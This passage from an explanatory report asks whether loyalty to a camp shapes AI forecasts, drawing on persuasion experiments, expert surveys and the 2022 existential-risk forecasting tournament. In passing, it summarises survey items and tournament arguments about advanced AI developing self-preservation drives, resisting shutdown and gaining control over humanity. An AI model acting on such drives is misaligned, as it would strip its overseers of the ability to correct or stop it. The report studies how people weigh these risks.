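where the interaction is the extra change when people see the cue and the argument together. If loyalty shut out arguments, the interaction would cancel much of the argument's effect. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found no evidence that it did. The cue moved people towards their leader, the argument moved them away, and the argument worked about equally well with or without the cue. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, repeated the analysis and confirmed the result.

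The cues in this experiment stated only a leader's position. *Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) notes that partisan media usually add talking points. AI camps also supply them, and a member who knows the standard reply to an argument may well find the argument less persuasive.

Loyalty can also affect persuasion by making people distrust the person or system making the argument. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic policy with ChatGPT after stating a view that most academic economists reject. Their views moved an average of 1.20 points on a five-point scale. Some participants had first read a warning that the chatbot's training data leaned towards the other party, and one version added a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician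 from that party. These warnings made the chatbot less persuasive.

The two experiments are compatible. A leader's position on waterboarding is little evidence of whether a Senate report is reliable, but a source's bias is a reason to discount its claims, even for someone with no loyalties. In arguments about AI, accusations that the other side is a cult or has something to sell are warnings about a biased source. They could keep the camps apart by lowering each side's trust in the other's evidence. Whether this makes forecasts worse depends on whether the accusations are true.

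Party labels can also influence views of technologies that most people know little about. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (2025) varied who delivered information about reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. On a scale from 0 to 10, a messenger from the respondent's own party raised support by 0.37 points among Republicans and 0.41 among Democrats, compared with one from the other party. Trust in the messenger rose more, by 1.03 and 1.26 points.

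People may rely on their group's cues because they lack other information rather than out of loyalty. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* reports two large experiments in which information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, while encouraging people to think harder did not. If this holds for AI forecasting, well-informed forecasters should depend less on their camp's cues than casual followers do.

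### Payments for correct answers

Some people may repeat their party's line in a survey without believing it, which survey researchers call partisan cheerleading. For example, Republicans tend to overstate inflation and unemployment under a Democratic president, and Democrats do the same under a Republican one. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) tested how much of this bias is sincere by offering small payments for correct answers. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Political Ignorance and Partisan Bias Go Down When Survey Respondents Are Rewarded*, the payments reduced partisan gaps by about 55%, which would shrink a 20-point gap to about 9 points.

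In a second experiment, Bullock and colleagues also paid some people for answering "don't know". Suppose a correct answer to a yes-or-no question earns $1 and "don't know" earns 60 cents. Someone with no idea can expect only 50 cents from guessing, so they would do better to answer "don't know". Someone who is 90% sure can expect 90 cents and should answer the question. The payments again shrank the gap sharply, and the answers showed that people often recognise how little they know. Much of the apparent disagreement about facts therefore came from cheerleading and partisan guesswork.

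The 45% of the gap that remained in the first experiment is a rough measure of sincere disagreement. Some people may have valued the pleasure of supporting their side more than the small payment, which would make sincere disagreement smaller than this figure. Others may have given the answer they expected the researchers to count as correct, which would make it larger.

Paying people for accuracy seems to reduce cheerleading more than wishful thinking. The football fans in Massey and colleagues' study kept overrating their favourite teams even when they could earn money for accuracy. Credit analysts also showed a partisan lean in their professional ratings. Casual answers to an unpaid AI survey probably contain some cheerleading, so gaps between camps in such surveys may exaggerate how far their beliefs differ. We can't assume the same of forecasters who have staked their reputations on a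 view.

### Experiments on beliefs about AI

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard University before and after a talk and a two-sided conversation about whether AI threatens humanity's existence. The median probability respondents gave to existential risk from advanced AI, if its development went unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Afterwards, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority.

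People who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less, with a correlation of −0.38 between familiarity and the size of the shift. They may have already heard many of the arguments, and a repeated argument contains little new evidence. They may also have started with higher estimates, which would leave less room for an increase. People whose estimates rose more also tended to gain more confidence in them, which the study takes as a sign that their beliefs had changed.

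A 20-point rise is large compared with the 5 points that Coppock considers typical, but the event was longer than a newspaper article and its audience had chosen to come. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the arguments and how much from the mood of the room or a wish to give the answer that seemed expected. If the shift faded at the rate Coppock describes, 7 to 10 points would remain after ten days. The rise also doesn't show whether the audience became more accurate, because nobody knows the true probability.

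The event shows at least that a few hours of argument can greatly change a general audience's views. That makes it more striking that alarmed and sceptical experts barely converged over eight weeks of debate. Parallel updating could explain this without assuming stubbornness. People who have heard most of the arguments have little left to learn from them, and if a debate presents evidence on both sides, its effects may largely cancel out.

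All of these comparisons depend on whether people's views on AI risk have come to signal which party they belong to. Kahan and colleagues stress that this happens with few factual questions. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics work or whether mobile phones are a health risk, and on these questions people at every level of scientific skill generally follow the evidence. A person could belong to an AI camp, with friends and a career inside it, while the wider public has no partisan view of AI. Experiments on Democrats and Republicans would then be a better guide to the camp's members than to the public.

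The COVID-19 pandemic shows how fast a new risk can become partisan. Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. information*, report that in March 2020, 89% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans approved of cancelling large gatherings. Travel restrictions were also popular with both parties that spring, but by autumn only about half of Republicans supported them. Support among Democrats remained higher.

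Baxter-King and colleagues also ran ten experiments with 85,191 respondents on how to encourage vaccination and mask-wearing. In October 2020, an endorsement from Trump made Republicans more willing to be vaccinated and Democrats less willing. By April 2021, endorsements from Biden and Barack Obama reduced willingness among unvaccinated people in both parties. Facts about the vaccines and official guidance on masks affected both parties similarly or, in some cases, affected neither. If AI risk becomes partisan, a prominent politician's endorsement could therefore make the other party's voters less receptive to a warning they might have accepted as plain information.

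## Surveys of AI experts and what membership predicts

Most of the persuasion experiments concern party politics, but the surveys cover AI forecasters themselves. They show how well a person's profession, employer or movement predicts what that person expects from AI. Few of the survey questions have resolved, so the surveys are better evidence of what each group expects than of which group is wrong.

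### Predictions within one's own lifetime

The oldest test of wishful thinking in AI forecasts is based on the Maes-Garreau hypothesis that people expect a technology they hope for to arrive near the end of their own expected lifetime, just early enough to benefit from it. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds to computers expected this to become possible shortly before they would otherwise die. The journalist Joel Garreau made a similar observation, and the writer Kevin Kelly named the pattern after both.

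In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this on a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They compared the predicted dates with the predictors' expected dates of death. If the hypothesis were right, the predictions would cluster just before the expected deaths, so a 30-year-old with 50 years left would predict AI in slightly under 50 years. Armstrong and Sotala found no such cluster. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead.

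A forecast of 20 years falls within the lifetime of most people under 60, so it isn't suspicious that many predictors expected to see AI themselves. If they had chosen dates they would live to see, older predictors would have given earlier dates, and they didn't. This is evidence against bias from the wish to live long enough to see AI, but hopeful and gloomy people of the same age might still give different dates.

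Armstrong and Sotala also found that the dates experts predicted looked much like everyone else's. AI Impacts later sorted the same collection into narrower groups and found the gap of about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers. That gap was about five years among the most bullish members of each group and at least 60 years among the least bullish. A person's specialty therefore predicted the forecast better than the broad label "expert" did.

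### The wording of the question

People who volunteer public predictions may be unusual, so later researchers approached a defined population instead. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some respondents predicted when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others predicted when "full automation of labour" would be possible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answers were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026).

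An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task could also do every occupation. The date forecast for automating every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for outperforming people at every task, yet it was 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines, which would justify some delay. But Grace and colleagues had told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

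Sarma and colleagues report that a question's framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. For example, a survey can ask for the chance of success by a given year instead of the year by which success has a given chance.

Wording also affected forecasts of disaster. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine, as happened when Tetlock's experts considered separate paths to the break-up of Canada.

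Differences between groups of respondents can also be large. In the first survey of this series, in 2016, respondents from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years and respondents from North America expected it in 74. The wording of the question made an even larger difference in the same survey. The median was about 45 years for machines that can do every task and about 120 years for machines that can do every job. Two camps' published dates are therefore comparable only if both camps were answering the same question.

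### AI as a tool or as an agent

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About 10% responded, and 111 people took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale of 1 to 5, and their answers formed two clusters.

Field's first cluster is the view of AI as a controllable tool. People who thought future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that we could always turn them off, that catastrophic risks were overstated and that AGI should come soon. The second cluster is the view of AI as an uncontrollable agent. People who expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control were more likely to say that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

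The safety researchers' answers differed sharply from those of other professions. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But the safety researchers' averages on all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven answered. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, so their shared views may reflect the fellowship's members more than the whole profession.

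Field also measured how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. About 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Familiarity with it correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Another was scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew this concept, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

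Field attributes much of the scepticism to unfamiliarity with the research. The selection problem already described is one reason to doubt this. Another is that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about standard machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could equally say that alarm comes from unfamiliarity with how the systems work. The quiz on safety terms also partly measures membership of one community, because some of the terms belong to that community's vocabulary. Somebody who knows "coherent extrapolated volition", the proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed, has probably spent time among people who worry about AI.

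A randomized experiment within the survey could have helped to separate knowledge from selection. Each participant read one of four passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news story about AI. Field found no clear effect on opinions and takes this as support for the idea that people have robust worldviews, which they may defend. But only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage. A comparison between two groups of that size has a standard error of roughly 0.3 standard deviations, three times the effect that Coppock considers typical of a persuasive message. Measuring opinions before and after the reading makes the test more precise, but probably not precise enough to detect an effect that small. The participants could therefore have been as persuadable as anyone else.

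### Differences between professions

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Tetlock, runs a much larger study that began in June 2025. Its panel answers a few precisely defined questions about once a month, and members can win prizes for accuracy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds. The panel had 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public.

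Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of expert professions on 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly meant faster AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The result contradicts the common belief that economists doubt AI's progress while industry workers exaggerate it.

Small differences could still exist. With about 70 people in each of two groups, this kind of test would miss a true difference of a third of a standard deviation about half the time. The same people gave forecasts for several dates, so the 408 comparisons overlap and the 12 extra significant results are hard to interpret.

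Membership in other groups predicted forecasts slightly better. When Murphy and colleagues compared randomly chosen experts with randomly chosen members of other groups, the expert gave the faster forecast more often than the other person did, by 9.8 percentage points against superforecasters and 16 against the public. Ignoring ties, the expert's forecast was faster about 55% of the time against a superforecaster and 58% against a member of the public. Guessing a person's group from a single forecast would therefore be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

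Individuals, by contrast, disagreed a great deal. A quarter of the experts gave AI at most a 30% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems (seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, and another quarter gave it at least 81%. Yet as groups, the professions, the superforecasters and the public all gave broadly similar forecasts. Murphy and colleagues split the variation in experts' forecasts with the formula

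total variance = average variance within forecasters + variance between forecasters.

Suppose one expert thinks AI will assist with 10% of working hours and another thinks 30%, and each gives a range with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average variance within forecasters is 10² = 100. The two central forecasts each lie 10 points from their mean of 20%, so the variance between forecasters is also 100, and each is half of the total. The split among the panel's experts was similar, with 49% of the variation within forecasters and 51% between them.

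Profession explains very little of that 51%. The rest is some mix of temperament, camp, private knowledge and careless answers, which the panel's published results don't separate. The experts' written explanations show that people can interpret the same evidence very differently. One expert saw nothing in the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release to suggest rapid progress over the next five years. Another thought that progress over about the same period had been immense. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training in the same organisations often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

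The panel's nearest measure of a camp, in the sense of a group with a shared view of AI, is affiliation with Effective Altruism rather than profession. This movement tries to direct resources where they do the most good, and many of its members work on AI risk. By a deliberately broad definition, 28% of respondents had ties to it, compared with 14% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues therefore gave these respondents less weight, which reduced their share to 12%, and saw no meaningful change in the overall results.

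That reassures anyone who uses the panel's averages, but it is a weak test of whether the affiliation matters. If affiliated experts' forecasts averaged D points higher than the others', cutting their share from 28% to 12% would lower the panel's average by 0.16 × D, so even a 20-point gap would move it by only about 3 points. Comparing affiliated and unaffiliated experts directly would be far more informative.

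### The disputed scenario question

Murphy and colleagues also described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030. In the rapid one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The experts predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the closest match to the world. This is an intersubjective forecast, a prediction of what other forecasters will say. The average expert's prediction for the rapid scenario was 23%, but the first version of the paper reported this as a 23% chance that the scenario would match the world most closely.

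The forum writer titotal shows why the two numbers can differ. Suppose that an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects about 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the panel's vote, if the scoring uses squared error, is

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%.

The same reasoning works in reverse. If she had answered 23%, she would have given rapid progress only about a 5% chance. Nobody knows how many respondents reasoned this way, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread the question.

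The researchers corrected the wording of their paper. They defended the question by arguing that a vote can be scored, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. They also argued that a stubborn forecaster's prediction of what colleagues will say can be more useful than the forecaster's own view. titotal accepts that the report's main findings don't depend on this question but would also have asked for the plain probability.

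The flaw is more serious for a comparison of camps than for the panel's overall results. An expert who is certain of rapid progress but thinks most colleagues will deny it should give a low number, and so should a sceptic who trusts the panel. The question can therefore hide the disagreement that a study of camps needs to measure. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, adds that even the slow scenario includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents may have taken that level of progress as a minimum because the researchers presented it as the slow case.

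### Changes of mind over nine months

In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question from the panel's first round, in which panellists had rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The forecaster Nate Silver modelled the scale on the one for earthquakes. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade", electricity is at level 8 and the rise of humans is at level 10. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

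Both groups moved in the same direction, but the more cautious one moved further, so the gap between them narrowed by about half. This differs from the parallel movement that Coppock describes. The narrowing would fit superforecasters starting with less information about AI and then catching up, although they may also have followed the experts' published forecasts.

The averages hide a lot of individual movement. About 15% of participants raised their forecasts by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. Some who lowered theirs may have had good reasons, but many of these changes could be noise, with people giving different answers to a hard question on different days. If so, some of the disagreement within any one round is also noise, which neither temperament nor camp will explain.

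On some questions, superforecasters seem to have gone from expecting slower AI progress than experts to expecting faster progress within a year. In the first three rounds, when the two groups' forecasts differed, the superforecasters predicted less progress 86% of the time. In 2026 the institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

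Superforecasters also expected AI to overtake them sooner than experts or the public did. In an earlier round, respondents forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy that the institute runs. The median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. If professional loyalty shaped these forecasts, the superforecasters should have given the latest date.

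They may not have seen it as much of a defeat, though. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that many of them thought the test favoured AI, because it has many questions on data-rich topics such as weather and sport and compares new AI systems with human scores from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in this. By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute was reporting, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that the best models had probably matched superforecasters. Good Judgment objected again, in *Not So Fast*, that the human scores were two years old.

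### Hopes and fears in the same groups

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's median probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The table shows this alongside forecasts of speed and of AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years.

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
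|---|---|---|---|
| AI succeeds at eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Major harm event by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Share who expect a positive overall effect | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

Superforecasters gave the highest probability of a major accident or attack and were also the most likely to expect a good overall result. The public was the least hopeful, but also the least likely to expect a major accident or attack. These groups therefore can't be placed on a single scale from optimism to pessimism. The reason may be that people who expect AI to be powerful expect more of both its benefits and its harms. But these are group medians, so the same individuals may not hold both views.

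The expected speed of AI progress also affects estimates of much larger disasters. The institute asked for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

Two people could agree that the risk is 10% if AI advances rapidly and 2% if it advances slowly, and still disagree about the overall risk. If one gives rapid progress an 80% chance and slow progress 20%, that person's overall estimate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%. If the other reverses the two chances, the estimate is 3.6%. An observer might call the first person gloomy and the second cheerful, although they differ only on how fast AI will advance.

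### Early signs of underestimation

The panel's first results suggest that most forecasters expected too little progress. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI model would score 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the score came from only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, but earlier models had together already solved three, so the advance was smaller than it looked.

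AI also came close to the panel's year-end forecasts of task length within weeks. In spring 2026, experts predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, and superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Task length would have to grow by a factor of about 2.6 from there to reach eight hours. Murphy and colleagues say this measure has probably been growing by a factor of 4 to 10 a year. Even at the lower rate, it would reach eight hours around the start of 2027, earlier than either group's median date.

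These early results are a biased sample of the eventual ones. When a question asks for the highest score by a certain date, a forecast can be proved too low as soon as a model exceeds it, but it can't be proved too high until the date has passed, so the first surprises will nearly always be underestimates of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute had already seen the same underestimation in fully resolved questions from a 2022 tournament. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three benchmarks.

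### An AI company's staff and the public

Where people work may predict their expectations of AI better than their profession does. *The AI expectations gap* (Anthropic, October 2026) compared Anthropic staff with US adults, both polled in August. Among the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Yet the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

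The groups agree about AI's present abilities, so their disagreement is less likely to come simply from the public being unaware of recent progress. They seem to disagree mainly about what comes next, where inside information may help the staff. Selection and influence may also play a part, and many of the staff have a financial stake in being right.

The expert panel can't show which of these matters most. Its industry members made forecasts similar to those of economists, but only 20 of the 76 worked for one of five leading AI companies. Employees of top AI laboratories made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who responded. Experts in general expect faster progress than the public, so some of the 52-point gap probably reflects knowledge of the field rather than employment at Anthropic. Asking AI researchers at universities the same question would show how much. If 85% of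 them also expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, company loyalty could explain very little of the gap, but if about 40% did, inside information, selection and loyalty would remain the main candidate explanations.

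## The 2022 tournament on existential risk

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which closed to forecasts a month before ChatGPT was released. Superforecasters and specialists estimated the chance that AI, nuclear weapons, disease or other dangers would devastate humanity by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also argued about their estimates in teams, whereas people who answer a survey rarely have to defend their forecasts to someone who disagrees. The participants forecast dozens of nearer-term events too, so the institute could later check whether those who most feared AI were better or worse forecasters than the rest.

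### Participants, stages and payments

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, describes it in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). He and Tetlock applied for funding in 2021, soon after the philosopher Toby Ord published his estimates of existential risk. They found no systematic survey of what a large group of people thought about these risks. The organisers spent about six months defining the questions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction.

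The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 80 were experts and 89 were superforecasters. Some published accounts say 89 were experts, but the full report lists 32 experts on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run risks in general, which adds up to 80.

To find experts, the organisers contacted universities, companies and research groups and advertised online. About 500 people applied, and analysts chose among them based on their publications and work history. Karger calls the resulting group a convenience sample. About 42% of the experts had attended an Effective Altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so involvement in that movement may partly explain differences between the two groups.

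Karger suspects that the most worried experts stayed away because they preferred to spend their time preventing disasters. Three superforecasters told him they weren't interested because they didn't think the risks were serious. If such refusals were common, the tournament missed the highest expert estimates and the lowest superforecaster estimates, and the real gap between the two groups is wider than the measured one.

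The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts alone.
2. They joined a team of their own kind, either superforecasters or experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion.
3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and everyone argued and revised again.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise a last time.

Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) counts 59 questions. The institute counts 172, probably because it treats each date as a separate question. Every participant answered the questions about existential risk and a random selection of 45 shorter-range ones. Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their reasoning as they went.

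Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments, and the winners received cash prizes. The organisers also set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to a subject with such slow feedback, and a bonus due in 2100 would motivate nobody. So for the long-range questions, participants gave their own estimates with no reward for accuracy, and earned money by predicting what other superforecasters and experts would say.

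### Estimates for 2100

Participants estimated the chances of human extinction and of a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. In the AI question, extinction included a fall in world population below 5,000. The table gives the median estimates at the end of the tournament. In the rows about AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in the row's subject.

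| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | about 0.004% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The groups' forecasts of extinction caused by AI differ by only 2.6 percentage points, but one is eight times the other. The ratio matters more in a cost-benefit calculation, because expected harm is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss. Clancy calls the tournament's forecasts the gold standard for estimating future biological catastrophes, but his results about the value of scientific research depend heavily on which group's numbers he uses.

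The two groups agreed about natural causes, for which the geological record provides a rough base rate. The experts therefore did not exaggerate every small probability. They may still have had a gloomy temperament, since temperament should have the least influence where there is good evidence.

The groups also disagreed more about AI's effects than about how fast it would progress. The experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and the superforecasters expected it in 2060. The experts thought AI would have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters thought it would by 2050. But the AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2–3%.

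A survey after the tournament asked for the probability of extinction if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who responded gave a median of 1%, up from the 0.225% they had given for AI extinction in the tournament. The AI experts gave 6%, up from 2%. The experts' median was therefore about six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times in the tournament. The survey defined extinction slightly differently, but the comparison suggests that most of the disagreement is about what happens after such systems exist.

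In the team discussions, the more worried participants doubted that developers could align AI systems with human values and thought people would give these systems more and more control anyway. The less worried expected regulation or caution to prevent this. They also argued that killing almost everyone would be extremely difficult, because many people live in deserts, on small islands or in isolated tribes, and an AI would have little reason to hunt them down.

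### Four months of argument

In the first round, before any discussion, the AI experts put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 6% and the superforecasters put it at 0.5%. By the end, these estimates had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, while the experts' estimate went from twelve times the superforecasters' to about eight times.

Both groups lowered their estimates rather than meeting in the middle. Coppock found similar parallel movement in his persuasion experiments. Karger warns against reading much into the narrowing of the gap between the groups. It was statistically significant if every forecast counts as independent, but teammates influenced one another, and news during the summer may have reassured the experts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither side materially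 changed the other's views.

Of the participants, 72 superforecasters and 39 experts completed all four stages, while 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out. Dropouts can shift the median forecast even if nobody changes their mind. For example, if five experts give estimates of 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%, and the two most worried leave, the median falls from 6% to 3%. Keeping the last answers of those who left avoids this problem but misses any later change in their views. Karger believes that the people who left would not have changed their forecasts much.

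Karger, who read the tournament's debates as they happened, thought some were excellent but others "felt like two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In a typical exchange, an expert would cite Ord's estimates, a superforecaster would reply that these were one philosopher's opinion, and neither would make progress. One superforecaster recalls that many of his colleagues saw recent AI progress as the latest round of hype, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He thought the discussion was spread over too many questions, and Karger now agrees that the tournament should have asked fewer.

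The failure to converge is therefore weak evidence that participants were closed-minded. Some may never have encountered the other side's best arguments, and others had probably heard them all. The institute later ran a more focused debate between alarmed and sceptical forecasters, which tests the first possibility.

### Criticisms of the estimates

In summer 2024 The Unjournal, which publishes outside evaluations of research, released two assessments of the tournament's report, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2*. *Deep Analysis*, an unverified, AI-generated comparison of the evaluations with the later journal paper, lists the main concerns. The evaluators questioned the choice of experts, the lack of training in forecasting, the effect of dropouts and the statistical methods. They also asked whether participants had anchored on the earlier estimates they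 were shown, adjusting too little from those numbers.

The worry about anchoring is reasonable. The background material for the question on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. The experts' first-round median was 6%. They may have reached a similar number independently or already known the published estimates. The direction of any bias is also unclear, since a very worried participant could have lowered an estimate to avoid looking eccentric. One participant who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22% suspected that others had treated Ord's 10% as the highest estimate they could respectably give.

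The statistical criticism is that the published margins of error show how much a group's median might have changed with a different sample of similar people, not how uncertain each forecaster was. People who argued in the same team for months are also not independent observations.

*Deep Analysis* also quotes the journal paper's concession that the lack of anonymity may have been a mistake. People find it harder to abandon a position once they have defended it in public. The design may therefore have encouraged loyalty to a camp, because participants spent a whole stage with their own group before they met the other.

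The institute's own survey of the public is perhaps the most worrying evidence. Several hundred people recruited online gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, similar to the estimates from the tournament. The researchers then showed the same people the known probabilities of some rare events and asked again. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million. The estimate for AI had shrunk by a factor of 600,000, while the estimates of experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of only eight.

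The lower answers are not necessarily better. When the researchers removed the rarest examples in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Experts and superforecasters are more used to small probabilities, so the change of format might affect them much less, but nobody had tested this when Karger gave the interview.

### High estimates for every danger

Participants who gave a high probability of disaster from AI tended to do the same for nuclear weapons and disease. Karger says the tournament's data cannot show whether this comes from excessive optimism and pessimism or from a belief about how fragile the world is. Someone who thinks governments usually respond badly to crises, for example, has a good reason to worry about all three risks.

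The dangers may also have a common cause. If AI makes it easier to design a pathogen or destabilises nuclear deterrence, a person who expects powerful AI soon should raise their estimates of several dangers at once, whatever their general view of humanity.

The survey of the public suggests another possibility, that people use small numbers differently. Suppose one participant gives 5% for AI and 1% each for nuclear war and disease, and another gives 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.1%. Both rate AI as five times as dangerous as either of the others. If the first thinks of 1% as "very unlikely" and the second reserves that phrase for 0.1%, they may hardly disagree. Yet across many such people, the estimates for all three dangers would be strongly correlated. Yates called this kind of habit in using numbers a response bias.

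The correlation is compatible with Heninger's finding that machine-learning researchers' answers showed no general sense of doom. One of his checks compared fear of extinction with the expected speed of AI progress, whereas the tournament correlation is between fears of different disasters. Karger also compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found little difference in their median forecasts of near-term events. Whatever raises some people's estimates of disaster does not seem to have much effect on how fast they expect AI to progress.

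### Predicting other people's answers

Participants who were best at predicting others' estimates tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among superforecasters, the best fifth of predictors put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at about 0.09%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among AI experts, the best fifth put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%, compared with 12% for all AI experts.

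If people who understand others' views are also better at judging distant events, this is a reason to trust the lower estimates. But low estimates could also have helped people to score well. Suppose two people both assume that others think as they do. The one who puts the chance of AI extinction at 20% will overshoot the experts' median of 3% by 17 percentage points and the superforecasters' 0.38% by nearly 20. The one who says 0.1% will miss by only 2.9 and 0.28 points. If the score depends on the distance in percentage points, the second person will score much better, even though both made the same assumption about others.

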